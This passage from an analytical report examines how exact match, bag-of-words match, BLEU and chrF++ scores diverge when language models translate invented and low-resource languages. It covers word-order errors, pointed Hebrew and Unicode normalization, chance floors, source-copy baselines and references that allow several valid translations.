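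Errors may cluster in this task for several reasons. If a source word occurs twice and the model looks up the wrong translation, it may repeat the mistake. If it misreads the structure of a sentence, it can put a whole clause in the wrong place. Some sentences are also harder than others. Petty, Goe and Linzen do not report how many errors each output contains, so their averages can't separate these causes.

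Experiments on other tasks also count against independence. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts for eight repetitive tasks, such as addition and reversing a list. They found that (1 − *r*)^length did not fit the accuracy well for any fixed error rate *r*. In their alternative, small inaccuracies in the way a model attends to its context add up, and the model makes an error when the total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When *q* = 2, it simplifies to

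accuracy = 1 − *e*^(−1/(*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task and *e* here is the constant 2.718. If accuracy is 90% at length 10, this formula gives 44% at length 20, while independent errors would give 81% (own calculations). Dependence between errors therefore need not make long outputs more reliable than the simple formula suggests. In these tasks a longer context made each step riskier, whereas the comparison above asks how errors are distributed among outputs at a given error rate.

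Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, offer a different alternative, based on a synthesis of earlier studies. They divide the *n* tokens of an output (words or parts of words) into *k* key tokens, which depend on distant context and have a high error rate, and the rest, which are easy to predict from nearby text:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*)

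Having two error rates does not by itself explain the surplus of perfect sentences. If four words out of 20 each have a 10% chance of error and the others are always right, 65.6% of sentences are perfect, compared with 66.8% if all 20 words have the same average risk of 2% (own calculations). A surplus would arise if, as Arbuzov and colleagues also argue, a wrong key token can lead the model to continue consistently with its mistake. They have not measured the quantities in their formula together on a single test. Their distinction between key and easy tokens also comes from natural text, whereas in an invented language with no familiar words, almost every word requires a lookup in the grammar.

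### Which errors affect which scores

How far the scores drift apart also depends on the kinds of errors a model makes. Petty, Goe and Linzen sorted incorrect outputs into overlapping categories, mostly by checking the words in each output against the two vocabularies. Incorrect outputs all score 0 on exact match, but their other scores vary with the type of error.

| Error | What the output contains | Bag-of-words match | BLEU | chrF++ |
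|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | A word of the target language that is not in the reference | 0 | No credit for the word or any sequence containing it | Some credit for shared letters |
| Source word left in | A word found only in the source vocabulary | 0 | Same as for a wrong word | Some credit if the languages share an alphabet |
| Omission | Too few of the necessary words | 0 | Lower, mainly through the brevity penalty | Lower recall |
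| Invented word | A word in neither vocabulary | 0 | Same as for a wrong word | Much credit if it is a near misspelling |
| Wrong order | The same set of words as the reference | 100, unless the number of repeats differs | No credit for sequences across the breaks | Usually a smaller loss |

GPT-5's most frequent errors were wrong words, source words left in and omissions. Any of these reduces bag-of-words match to 0, which helps explain why, for this model, bag-of-words match stays much closer to exact match than BLEU does. Invented words and characters from the wrong script were both common in the script test. In one long Cyrillic output, one word contains a letter from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and another contains an Abkhaz letter. Bag-of-words match and BLEU give no credit for such a word.

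BLEU and chrF++ are both higher when the output leaves out a word than when it replaces the word with an unrelated one, at least in the seven-word example from the previous section. The chrF++ score is 80.7 without the last word and 78.5 with an unrelated word in its place. A close misspelling of the word scores higher than an omission on chrF++ but not on BLEU.

Real outputs often combine several errors. The table gives scores for two more example outputs from Petty, Goe and Linzen (own calculations, with exponential smoothing for BLEU).

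| Output | Bag-of-words overlap | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six words, one wrong and one moved | 83.3 | 24.3 | 66.5 |
| Five words, with English "the" instead of "xarpocxabsog" | 80.0 | 30.2 | 53.9 |

BLEU is lower for the first output because the moved word and the wrong word leave no correct three-word sequence. chrF++ is lower for the second because "the" replaces a 12-letter word that makes up more than a third of the reference. Bag-of-words overlap is nearly the same for both.

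The count of ordering errors understates how often models misplace words, especially with large grammars, because it includes only outputs that contain exactly the right words. For the first output, the reference is "sgobfuc dfur duvbbat sgobfuc kurur sec", and the model produced "duvbbat sgobfuc dfur sgobfuc duyztagduc sec". The model moved "duvbbat" to the front, but it also used the wrong word "duyztagduc", so the output counts only as a wrong-word error.

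### Many orders, one BLEU score

BLEU responds to wrong order, but it cannot identify the right order among many wrong ones. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, showed this by dividing an output wherever two neighbouring words do not form a pair found in the reference. The resulting blocks can go in any order without lowering BLEU, because every matching sequence lies inside a block. If an output has *k* words and *b* matching pairs, there are *k* − *b* blocks and therefore

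(*k* − *b*)! = (*k* − *b*) × (*k* − *b* − 1) × … × 1

ways to arrange them. Their example is an 18-word translation with 10 matching pairs. It has eight blocks and 40,320 possible arrangements, including one that begins "which will he was" and makes no sense. For some sentences from a strong system in a 2005 evaluation, the number was above 10⁷³.

The moved-word output, "sotkob mgimokov ir tuh paj gtel bkecgsix", has seven words and four matching pairs, so it has three blocks: "sotkob", "mgimokov" and the remaining five words. These blocks can be arranged in six ways. Three arrangements have the same BLEU of 66.9, two score 84.1 because one more pair matches, and the last is the correct sentence, which scores 100 (own calculations). The formula therefore counts arrangements that score *at least* as high as the output, not only those with the same score.

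Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that the closer a translation is to the reference, the fewer ways there are to reorder its words without lowering its BLEU score. Difficult grammars have the opposite effect, because the model's translations match less of the reference. A 20-word output with 15 matching pairs of adjacent words can be arranged in 120 ways, while one with five matching pairs can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion (own calculations). BLEU therefore becomes a weaker measure of word order as the task gets harder.

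Replacing one wrong word with another can also leave BLEU unchanged. In Callison-Burch and colleagues' example, "when" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not change the score. These variants are artificial, and a translation system would not produce most of them.

Ordering errors are common in some of the model outputs reported by Petty, Goe and Linzen. On the smallest grammar in their size test, which has 57 rules, GPT-5-nano has a bag-of-words match of 80.4 and an exact match of 4.6, so about three quarters of its outputs contain the right words in the wrong order. These errors leave the four scores far apart, with BLEU at 43.8 and chrF++ at 85.6.

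## How can a score look respectable when every translation is wrong?

BLEU and chrF++ give credit for parts of a sentence, so a set of outputs can score well above zero without containing a single correct translation. Petty and colleagues report three very different cases:

| Model and task | Exact match | Bag-of-words match | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b, new word order, 46 rules | 0 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 74.0 |
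| GPT-5, Hebrew with vowel points, 46 rules | 0 | 0 | 12.3 | 49.6 |
| Gemma-3-1b, Latin script, 57 rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.8 |

Gemma-3-12b often produced the right words in the wrong order. Gemma-3-1b probably translated nothing, and its points come from letters that almost any two texts in the Latin alphabet share. The Hebrew result is harder to explain. Exact match may have rejected many translations that were nearly or even completely right.

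### The right words in the wrong order

In the word-order test, the source language has subject–verb–object order (SVO), and the target language has SVO, SOV or OVS order. With a grammar of 46 rules, Gemma-3-12b scores as follows:

| Target order | Exact match | Bag-of-words match | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO | 37.1 | 39.2 | 76.1 | 85.6 |
| SOV | 0 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 74.0 |
| OVS | 0 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 65.5 |

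The model finds the right words about as often for SOV as for SVO. About 99 of roughly 240 SOV outputs have the right words, but none has them in the right order. Of the SVO outputs with the right words, about 95% also have them in the right order. The simplest explanation is that the model translates word by word and keeps the source's word order, which works only if the two languages have the same order.

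A perfect word-by-word translation would score even higher. Take a seven-word sentence made from the vocabulary in Petty and colleagues' sample prompt, with an article, an adjective and a noun on each side of the verb:

- Correct SOV translation: marjiy daptar ligyun qehqojfer wekjil walfultev **tuvrol**
- Word-by-word translation: marjiy daptar ligyun **tuvrol** qehqojfer wekjil walfultev

The second version scores 100 on bag-of-words match, 42.7 on BLEU and 87.4 on chrF++ (own calculations, with exponential smoothing for BLEU). Both noun phrases are intact, so most character sequences and four of the six word pairs match. But the verb is in the wrong place for a subject-object-verb language, and if the language has no case endings, a reader might not be able to tell the subject from the object.

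The size test also uses an SVO source and an SOV target. Gemma-3-12b gets no sentence right at any grammar size there, but its other scores fall steadily:

| Rules | Exact match | Bag-of-words match | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 76.5 |
| 77 | 0 | 19.6 | 30.1 | 71.8 |
| 117 | 0 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 60.0 |
| 837 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 22.7 |
| 4,037 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 15.7 |
| 6,037 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |

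Exact match can't distinguish between the model finding most of the words with 57 rules and the same model producing almost nothing useful with 6,037 rules. The lenient scores can, so they are informative even when no translation is correct. But a chrF++ of 76.5 does not mean that about three quarters of the sentences are right.

GPT-5-nano shows the same pattern on longer sentences. In the size test, it translates none of the sentences of 13 to 18 words correctly. Averaged over all grammar sizes, 30.7% of its outputs for these sentences still contain exactly the right words in the wrong order, and the full set of outputs scores 18.7 on BLEU and 49.4 on chrF++.

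### Hebrew with vowel points

Hebrew letters mostly stand for consonants. Writers can add small signs called points, most of which show the vowels, but modern texts usually leave them out. In the script test, GPT-5 translates almost perfectly into Hebrew letters without points when the grammar has 46 rules. With points, no model, including GPT-5, translates any sentence correctly at any grammar size or sentence length.

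Petty and colleagues interpret this as a failure to produce unfamiliar text. They suggest that models tend to produce character sequences similar to those in their training data, even when the prompt contains the exact words required. Elsewhere in the experiment, accuracy does vary by script. With 826 rules, GPT-5-mini gets 80.0% of sentences right in plain Latin letters, 76.2% in Cyrillic and 40.8% in unpointed Hebrew.

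But the result for pointed Hebrew is odd in two ways. First, small marks do not cause trouble in general, since GPT-5 with 46 rules scores 98.3 on exact match for Latin letters with accents and similar marks. Second, models of very different ability lose almost the same share of their chrF++ score. The table shows the results with 46 rules; the last column was calculated for this report.

| Model | Exact match, no points | chrF++, no points | Exact match, points | chrF++, points | Share of chrF++ kept |
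|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 100 | 0 | 49.6 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6 | 98.6 | 0 | 49.4 | 50% |
| GPT-5-nano | 49.2 | 94.8 | 0 | 45.6 | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 43.3 | 87.7 | 0 | 43.2 | 49% |

All four models have similar losses on pointed Hebrew, which suggests a regular mismatch between their outputs and the references. If pointed Hebrew were just difficult, GPT-5 should handle it better than Gemma-3-12b does, and at least a few short sentences should be right. With larger grammars, GPT-5 still keeps 41% to 45% of its unpointed score.

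The models may have left out some or all of the points, as most Hebrew texts do. This would be an error, since the prompt gives the words with points and asks for an accurate string, but it is different from not knowing the translation. In their error analysis, Petty and colleagues count an output with no points at all as a script error.

Another possibility is that the models produced the right points but the computer stored them differently. In Unicode, the standard for encoding text, each point is normally a separate character that follows its letter. If a letter has two points, they can come in either order, and the word looks the same on the screen. The word for "Sabbath", *shabbat*, has two such letters. People often type the dot that distinguishes *sh* from *s*, or the dot called dagesh, before the vowel:

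| Version | Characters, in order |
|---|---|
| Often typed | shin, shin dot, patah, bet, dagesh, qamats, tav |
| Normalized | shin, patah, shin dot, bet, qamats, dagesh, tav |
| Without points | shin, bet, tav |

Unicode normalization converts equivalent versions of a text into one standard version. Every mark has a fixed class number, and normalization sorts the marks on each letter by this number. The vowels patah and qamats have the numbers 17 and 18, dagesh has 21 and the shin dot has 24, so the vowels come first. Normalization also splits single Unicode characters that combine a Hebrew letter with a point, but NFC, the most common form of normalization, joins many Latin letters with their accents. This difference could explain why accented Latin text is unchanged by a step that changes pointed Hebrew, for example if some program normalized the text before or after the model received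 it.

Scored against the typed version, the normalized version of *shabbat* gets 0 on exact match, bag-of-words match and BLEU, and 14.3 on chrF++. The two versions share all seven characters but no two-character sequence. Without its points, the word scores 12.1 on chrF++ (own calculations). So neither mismatch would produce a score near 50 if every word had as many points as *shabbat*. The mismatches in GPT-5's output must be sparser.

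A rough calculation gives an idea of how thinly the errors may be spread. If every word had seven characters, including points, and one character in seven were wrong at random, about a third of the words would be intact and chrF++ would be about 51. BLEU would be about 14 for six-word sentences and 7 for 34-word sentences (own calculations, with exponential smoothing). GPT-5's BLEU, averaged over grammar sizes, is 11.7 for the shortest group of sentences and 6.6 for the longest. A single recurring problem with some of the points could therefore account for the scores. But wrong letters would have the same effect as wrong points, so the calculation can't identify the problem.

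Petty and colleagues do not report normalizing the outputs or the references. Rescoring the existing outputs would settle most of the question:

| Change to both output and reference | What a large rise in exact match would mean |
|---|---|
| Normalize the text | The letters and points were right but stored differently |
| Remove all points | The letters were right and the trouble lay in the points |

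The order of these steps matters because removing the points hides differences in how the text is stored as well as missing or wrong points. If exact match rose only after the second step, the researcher would next count how many points were missing and how many were wrong. If it stayed low after both steps, the models must also have chosen wrong letters or words, and Petty and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger. NFC and NFD, the other common form, work equally well for Hebrew because both separate letters from points.

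A copying test would also help. If a model can't repeat a pointed word from its prompt, grammar isn't the cause. Comparing the stored characters would then show whether the model or another program changed the word.

The nearly equal losses make a shared problem with the points more likely than a general inability to translate into Hebrew. The models may have left out the points, since they presumably all learned from mostly unpointed Hebrew. A storage problem would fit the losses equally well, but it also requires the invented words to contain letters with two points, or single characters with a point attached, which the scores can't confirm. Until someone rescores the outputs, the zero is weak evidence about what the models can translate.

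### Points for using the same alphabet

Gemma-3-1b, the smallest model in the experiment, scores between 10.8 and 11.2 on chrF++ and 0 on BLEU at all four grammar sizes it could process in the size test, from 57 rules to 837. A chrF++ score that barely changes when the grammar grows nearly fifteenfold is unlikely to measure success at translation.

The script test suggests that the points come from characters the output shares with the reference. The model's chrF++ is 9.8 to 10.5 when the target uses Latin script. It falls to 4.0 to 4.5 when the target has accents and similar marks, since fewer characters match, and to 0 when the target is in Cyrillic or Hebrew. The model probably kept writing in plain Latin letters, which match nothing in a Cyrillic or Hebrew reference.

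These scores are about what chance would produce. If an output contained exactly the same letters as the reference but shared no sequence of two or more letters with it, only one of the eight components of chrF++ would be above zero, and the score would be 100/8, or 12.5 (own calculation). Two long texts in the same alphabet share many letters, and some letter pairs will also match.

This also means that longer sentences can score higher without being translated any better. In the size test, Gemma-3-1b's chrF++ rises from 8.9 for sentences of 3 to 8 words to 12.0 for those of 23 to 50 words. GPT-5, which does translate, falls from 99.0 to 96.2 over the same range. Gemma-3-12b's score of 12.0 with 6,037 rules is close to what Gemma-3-1b gets on much smaller grammars, so there is little reason to think it reflects any translation.

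Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages*, measured a chrF++ floor, the score that wrong translations get. They used 68 sentences of literary prose available in English and in four related languages of Russia: Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt. They paired each reference with a wrong sentence from the same set and scored the pair as if one were a translation of the other. The floor was 11.5 for English and between 9.3 and 10.8 for the four Uralic languages.

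This method uses real sentences, so it accounts for common words as well as letters. Fluent English gets points for "the" and "and" whatever the sentence is about. One Erzya sentence has the English reference "He fired his shotgun and smashed the merchant's head." The model Qwen3.8-27B translated it as "The cold wind and the rain poured down in sheets." The translation scores 16.9 on chrF++ and 4.9 on BLEU (own calculations, with exponential smoothing for BLEU). Both sentences contain "and", "the" and a full stop, and they share most of their single letters.

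An expert linguist read all 68 of this model's translations from Erzya into English, made without a dictionary or other help, and accepted none. They still scored 20.2 on chrF++, which is 8.7 points above the floor, and 3.8 on BLEU. In 54 of them, the linguist found that the model had replaced the whole situation or made several major changes. The other 14 had narrower errors: nine replaced an important meaning, four left something out and one changed who was involved.

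So some of the 8.7 points probably reflect correct fragments. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen warn that a rejected sentence could still have useful content. To be accepted, a translation had to describe the same event with the same participants and add or omit nothing of substance, but it did not need to be fluent or use the reference's wording. A single linguist judged the translations, and the verdicts rise and fall with chrF++ across conditions. They show that a score well above the floor does not guarantee even one acceptable translation.

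### How can an output score below the floor?

Chelombitko and Hämäläinen report much worse results for translation from English into the four Uralic languages. Average chrF++ scores ranged from 2.0 to 5.4, depending on the language and the help the models received. An unrelated sentence in the right language would have scored at least about twice as high.

The range describes averages over ten models, although the article's text applies it to every model. Individual scores run from 0.1 to 22.6. The best results came from Qwen3.8-27B with software tools for looking up words and analysing their forms. It scored 22.6 into Komi-Zyrian, 21.7 into Erzya and 17.6 into Moksha, all well above the floor, but only 7.8 into Udmurt. The linguist did not judge translations in this direction, so it is unclear how many were correct.

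A score below the floor is possible because the floor comes from well-formed text in the target language. Many outputs were not that. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen sorted the outputs by form:

| Output into the Uralic languages | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| None of the problems below | 72.0% | 42.5% |
| Copied the source sentence | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| Other text in the source language | 11.0% | 22.9% |
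| Repeated itself or ran far too long | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Empty | 0.1% | 6.8% |

The four languages use the Cyrillic alphabet, so an English output can match little except punctuation in the reference translation. With tools, about 41% of the outputs were in English and another 7% were empty (own calculation), so nearly half could score almost nothing.

Without tools, only about 15% were in English, yet the averages were still below the floor. Endless repetition may be part of the reason. When counts are pooled over the whole test, a few outputs stuck in a loop can lower a model's overall score. Suppose all outputs match their references no better than unrelated sentences do, with precision and recall both at 10. If repetition in a few of them makes the total output ten times as long as it should be, without adding matches, precision falls to 1 and chrF++ falls from 10 to 3.6 (own calculation).

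The check on form is also fairly weak. It detects text in the source language but does not confirm that the output is in the target language, so a Russian sentence might pass as Moksha.

A score below the floor is therefore a sign of a problem more basic than poor translation. It doesn't mean that the model is less capable than one that returns a random Komi sentence, since a model could easily gain several points by answering with fluent but irrelevant text without translating any better.

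### Copying the source

A model can also earn points by returning the source sentence untranslated. The source-copy baseline is the score for doing this with every sentence. This baseline depends on what the two languages have in common.

In the synchronous grammar from the first section, "sirlob rofxew livhuj" translates as "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj". Copying the source scores 6.3 on chrF++ (own calculation), because the invented vocabularies share an alphabet but no words. If the target were in Cyrillic, copying would score 0.

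Jeong and colleagues calculated source-copy baselines for the 21 constructed languages in their collection. Their main test measures what models already know, because the prompt did not describe the language as it did in Petty and colleagues' work. The first two columns below show average chrF++ scores for the ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. I calculated the last column.

| Direction and vocabulary | Score | Score minus copy baseline | Implied copy baseline |
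|---|---|---|---|
| English to language, invented | 9.2 | −1.8 | 11.0 |
| English to language, derived from natural languages | 21.3 | +5.9 | 15.4 |
| Language to English, invented | 14.5 | +4.5 | 10.0 |
| Language to English, derived from natural languages | 35.2 | +20.1 | 15.1 |

For invented vocabularies, the copy baseline is 10 or 11, similar to the floors that Chelombitko and Hämäläinen measured. An English sentence resembles its Klingon translation about as much as it resembles any other text in Latin letters. When the vocabulary comes from natural languages, the baseline is about 5 points higher.

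When translating into languages with invented vocabularies, the open-weight models score lower on average than if they had copied the English sentence. In Klingon, for example, "A woman is reading." is "laDtaH be'." Qwen3.5-27B answered with "qap'" five times, which scores 3.1 on chrF++, while copying the English sentence would have scored 8.1 (own calculations). OLMo-2-7B answered with "nuqneH", a well-known Klingon greeting. The two proprietary models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both translated the sentence correctly. On average, they score 15.6 points above the copy baseline for languages of this kind.

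Subtracting the baseline also changes how large a difference looks. When translating into constructed languages, the open-weight models have a raw score of 21.3 for derived vocabularies and 9.2 for invented ones. Copying the source produces 4.4 points of this 12.1-point difference. The remaining 7.7 points can't come from copying alone, which supports Jeong and colleagues' conclusion that familiar vocabulary helps models translate (own calculations).

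Copying matters even more for a mixed language such as Russenorsk, a pidgin that Russian and Norwegian traders once used. It took words about equally from both languages. In *Smotrom tvoja på ander drogoj verden! Resurrecting Dead Pidgin with Generative Models*, Tikhonov, Bykova and colleagues (2025) compiled a dictionary from surviving sources and gave it to language models, together with example sentences and hypotheses about the grammar. The models then translated modern Russian and Norwegian texts into Russenorsk. Tikhonov and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of these reconstructions is hard to verify because the language is extinct and few texts survive.

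An overlap score would be a poor substitute for a speaker here. "Good morning" is *dobra morgen* in Russenorsk, *god morgen* in Norwegian and *dobroe utro* in Russian. Returning each of the source phrases unchanged gives these scores (own calculations):

| Copied source | chrF++ against *dobra morgen* |
|---|---|
| Norwegian *god morgen* | 39.0 |
| Russian *dobroe utro*, written in Latin letters | 16.4 |
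| The same Russian phrase in Cyrillic | 0 |

Without the baselines, someone might conclude that a system translates better from Norwegian than from Russian when it is only copying.

### Names that stay the same

Even unrelated languages have some words in common, particularly names of people and places. A model may be right to leave "London" untranslated. If a test contains many names, a model can gain points by copying them, which shows little about its knowledge of the language.

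In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on FLORES+, a widely used collection of English sentences with translations into more than 200 languages. They had GPT-4o find the names in each English sentence. The "translation" was these names followed by the word "dummy" 50 times, which made it long enough to avoid BLEU's brevity penalty. If a sentence had no names, the output was empty and scored 0. They included only languages written in the Latin alphabet, where copied names have the best chance of matching.

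Every language had an average score above zero on both BLEU and chrF++. Taguchi and colleagues consider this a weakness of the collection, because the outputs contain no translation. But the average BLEU was only 0.29, which must be on a scale of 0 to 100. On a scale of 0 to 1, it would be equivalent to 29, and the filler words make that practically impossible because an output would need about 22 correctly copied words in a row to reach it (own calculation).

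Smoothing may account for much of the 0.29. An output with one matching copied word and 50 wrong filler words has no matching word pairs or longer sequences. Scored on its own, it gets a BLEU of 0.71 with exponential smoothing, which Taguchi and colleagues used, and 0 without it (own calculations). With chrF++, the filler can also raise the score, because the letters of "dummy" occur in many references.

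The experiment therefore shows that names alone can produce a positive score, but not that they contribute much to an ordinary one. It may also understate their effect, because the filler lowers precision in a way that a real translation would not. Replacing only the names in a system's actual outputs and measuring how far the scores fall would give a better estimate.

Petty and colleagues' grammars largely avoid the problem, because the names have translations too. In the sample prompt, the name "livhuj" becomes "vacfaq", so leaving it unchanged is an error.

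## When is exact match the wrong test?

Exact match assumes that a sentence has one correct translation, that the reference is that translation, and that the scoring program recognises identical texts as identical. The last assumption may not hold for pointed Hebrew. The second can also fail, and the first is false for most sentences in human languages.

Exact match checks whether an output is identical to the reference translation. If a sentence has other correct translations, exact match scores them as wrong.

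### Verbs with several accepted forms

Even a formal grammar can allow several answers. In an example from Petty and colleagues, the source verb *lam* is the same for every subject, but the target verb is *torik* for "I", *toro* for "he" or "she" and *toron* for "they". The model has to choose the form that fits the subject.

Exact match accepted any of these three forms, so it would count *ni toro* as correct, even though this is like saying "I walks" and the pronoun shows which form is needed. A sentence with three such verbs would have 27 accepted translations, but normally only one with correct agreement (own calculation).

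That is how GPT-5's exact match (40.8) can exceed its bag-of-words match (28.3) with 25 rules. The figures fit a sample of 240 sentences, with 98 exact matches but only 68 outputs that contain the reference's words, so at least 30 of the 98 must differ from the reference (own calculation). Exact match is higher than bag-of-words match for all three GPT-5 models at every grammar size, by 9 to 16 points for GPT-5.

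In this condition, exact match is the more lenient of the two scores. It ignores agreement, the feature the test varies, and checks whether the model chose a possible translation of the verb. With a single reference, GPT-5's exact match could not have exceeded 28.3. It was probably close to that, since the two scores are almost always equal in the other three agreement conditions (own inference).

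### An unexplained ceiling near 40

The results are also strange where the translation should be unambiguous. The table shows exact match with 25 rules.

| Languages that mark agreement | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.6 | 99.6 | 88.7 |
| Source only | 40.0 | 40.0 | 34.6 |
| Both | 44.6 | 44.2 | 30.0 |
| Target only | 40.8 | 40.8 | 27.9 |

Adding agreement to either language cuts GPT-5's score by more than half, even with this tiny grammar. Ambiguity does not explain the drop. If only the source marks agreement, three source forms correspond to one target form, so the model has no choice to make. If both languages mark it, the forms in Petty and colleagues' example pair up one to one. If only the target marks it, the model does have a choice, but exact match is supposed to accept every option.

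GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also have suspiciously similar scores. When only the source marks agreement, both models have an exact match of 40.0 with 25 rules, 42.1 with 50 and 100 rules, and 31.2 with 1,000 rules. Their BLEU scores differ by at most 0.2 points and their chrF++ scores by at most 0.1. Unrelated mistakes are unlikely to produce such similar results, so the two models probably gave the same answer to nearly every sentence (own inference).

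GPT-5-nano's score supports the same conclusion. Suppose the scoring can accept a correct answer for only 40% of the sentences, and GPT-5-nano translates 88.7% of those correctly, its rate without agreement. It would then score 35.5, close to its actual 34.6 (own calculation).

A fixed ceiling doesn't fully explain the scores. Between 25 and 10,000 rules, GPT-5 falls from 99.6 to 72.9 without agreement, but only from 40.0 to 35.8 when the source marks agreement. With a fixed ceiling of 40, the second score would be about 29 at 10,000 rules. The ceiling may vary from one set of sentences to another. A grammar with agreement may also contain fewer different verbs, because each verb takes several rules.

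The outputs that fail exact match seem to be mostly right. With 25 rules and agreement only in the source, they average 71 BLEU and 83 chrF++, if the printed scores are averages over sentences. Under the simple error formula used earlier, both scores correspond to about one wrong word in eight (own calculations). This could mean that the errors are confined to the verbs.

The two main remaining explanations are that the references or the checking program rejected valid translations, or that both models misread the agreement rules in the same way. A scoring problem seems more likely, because GPT-5 handles grammars of this size almost perfectly when they have no agreement rules. But both models could have misread the rules if the verb forms were presented unclearly. The sample prompt that Petty and colleagues print does not show how those forms are presented, because it comes from a grammar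 without agreement.

A parser could largely settle whether exact match is rejecting valid translations. For each rejected output, it would check whether the grammar can build that output together with the source sentence. If it can, the output is a valid translation under the rules and the scoring is at fault. If it can't, the position of the wrong words would show what the models got wrong. The same check could replace exact match whenever a synchronous grammar allows several answers, because it tests directly whether an output is in *T*.

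### Billions of translations for one sentence

For human languages, nobody can list all the members of *T*. Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to get close in *HyTER* by asking annotators to write alternative English translations for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. The annotators entered alternatives for short phrases, then combined them into longer ones.

The six-word Spanish phrase *el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi*, for example, has at least 60 English translations (own calculation). An annotator might translate the office as "prime-minister", "PM", "prime minister", "head of government" or "premier". Each term fits two word orders, as in "the Italian premier" and "the premier of Italy", which makes 10 versions. The name can be "Silvio Berlusconi" or just "Berlusconi", and Dreyer and Marcu give three ways of combining it with the title. Choices elsewhere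 in the sentence multiply the number further.

A single annotator typically produced millions of translations per sentence. When Dreyer and Marcu pooled all the annotators' work, the median was 21 billion for Arabic and 26 billion for Chinese. Not all of these were good English. The researchers showed three English speakers the translations in the collection closest to actual human and machine outputs, and at least one speaker considered 90% of them grammatical.

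Even these collections did not contain every translation that a professional had produced independently. Turning such a translation into the closest one in the collection took edits amounting to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were minor, such as leaving out an optional "the" or replacing "that" with "this". Exact match would reject many good translations even with billions of references.

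More references do help scores that give partial credit. Dreyer and Marcu compared human translations with those of five machine translation systems on 82 of the sentences for each language. The table converts their figures so that 100 is the best score.

| Score | Arabic, human | Arabic, machine | Chinese, human | Chinese, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference | 40.1 | 30.9 | 28.1 | 15.7 |
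| BLEU, three references | 58.5 | 42.6 | 45.8 | 24.8 |
| Human rating | 94.7 | 49.6 | 95.7 | 51.6 |

A professional translation from Chinese gets a BLEU score of only 28.1 against a single reference, although human judges rate it as nearly perfect. The human translations from Arabic score 9 points higher than the machine translations on BLEU, but 45 points higher when people judge them. A low BLEU score against a single reference can therefore mean that a translation is bad or just that it uses different words.

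Dreyer and Marcu's score, HyTER, counts the edits needed to turn an output into the nearest translation in the collection and divides by the length of that translation. It separated human from machine translations better than BLEU did. But each annotator needed 2 to 2.5 hours per sentence, and the researchers recommend two or three annotators. At 4 to 7.5 hours per sentence, a test of 240 sentences would take 960 to 1,800 hours (own calculation). Annotators for a little-documented language would also be hard to find.

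### References that are free or simply wrong

The English reference in Chelombitko and Hämäläinen's Uralic study is a free literary translation. They argue that scoring translations against it mainly rewards agreement with one translator's wording, so they base their conclusions on a linguist's judgments instead.

These verdicts still depended on the reference. Qwen3.8-27B translated one Erzya sentence as "The mother's angry scream was heard from the grove", while the reference was "From outside came an angry woman's voice". The linguist rejected the output because neither a mother nor a grove appears in the reference. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen note that only a check against the Erzya sentence could show whether these details are errors. Replacing an automatic score with a human judge therefore does not remove the problem if the judge also works from the reference.

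Some references aren't translations at all. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, tested translation from English into two West African languages, using sentence pairs from large collections that other researchers had gathered from the web. They later rated a random sample of 50 pairs, which averaged 2.94 out of 5 for quality. Three of the 50 had severe problems.

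The problems were worst in Fongbe, which has 2.3 million speakers. The reference for one English sentence, "Speaking of demand, let's get right to it", was in Chinese written in Latin letters. The reference for another was garbled by a text-encoding error. A perfect Fongbe translation would fail exact match in both cases. If 6% of a test's references were unusable, even a perfect system could not score above 94 (own calculation). Three cases are too few to estimate that share reliably.

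Lenient scores don't solve this problem. A correct Fongbe translation might get a few chrF++ points for letters it shares with the Chinese text, but these points don't measure its quality. Adjovi and colleagues argue that comparisons between systems remain informative, since every system is scored against the same references, but that readers should be cautious about the absolute scores. A synchronous grammar avoids this contamination because it generates the reference along with the source sentence, although the agreement results suggest that scoring can still go wrong.

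### Differences hidden by a zero

Exact match can also be uninformative when it is entirely fair. On the smallest grammar in the size test, with 57 rules, two Gemma models both get every sentence wrong:

| Model | Exact match | Bag-of-words match | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 0 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 76.5 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 11.2 |

Exact match does not show that the two models fail in different ways. The larger model often has the right words in the wrong order, while the smaller one scores about what chance would produce. Improving them would require work on word order for the larger model and on nearly everything for the smaller one.

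A score of zero also leaves the true success rate uncertain. A model that translates 1% of such sentences correctly would still get all 240 wrong about 9% of the time. The chance of a complete failure drops below 5% only when the success rate reaches about 1.25% (own calculations). For tasks near the limit of a model's ability, a researcher would need far more sentences to distinguish small success rates from zero, whereas a lenient score can reveal a difference with the existing sentences.

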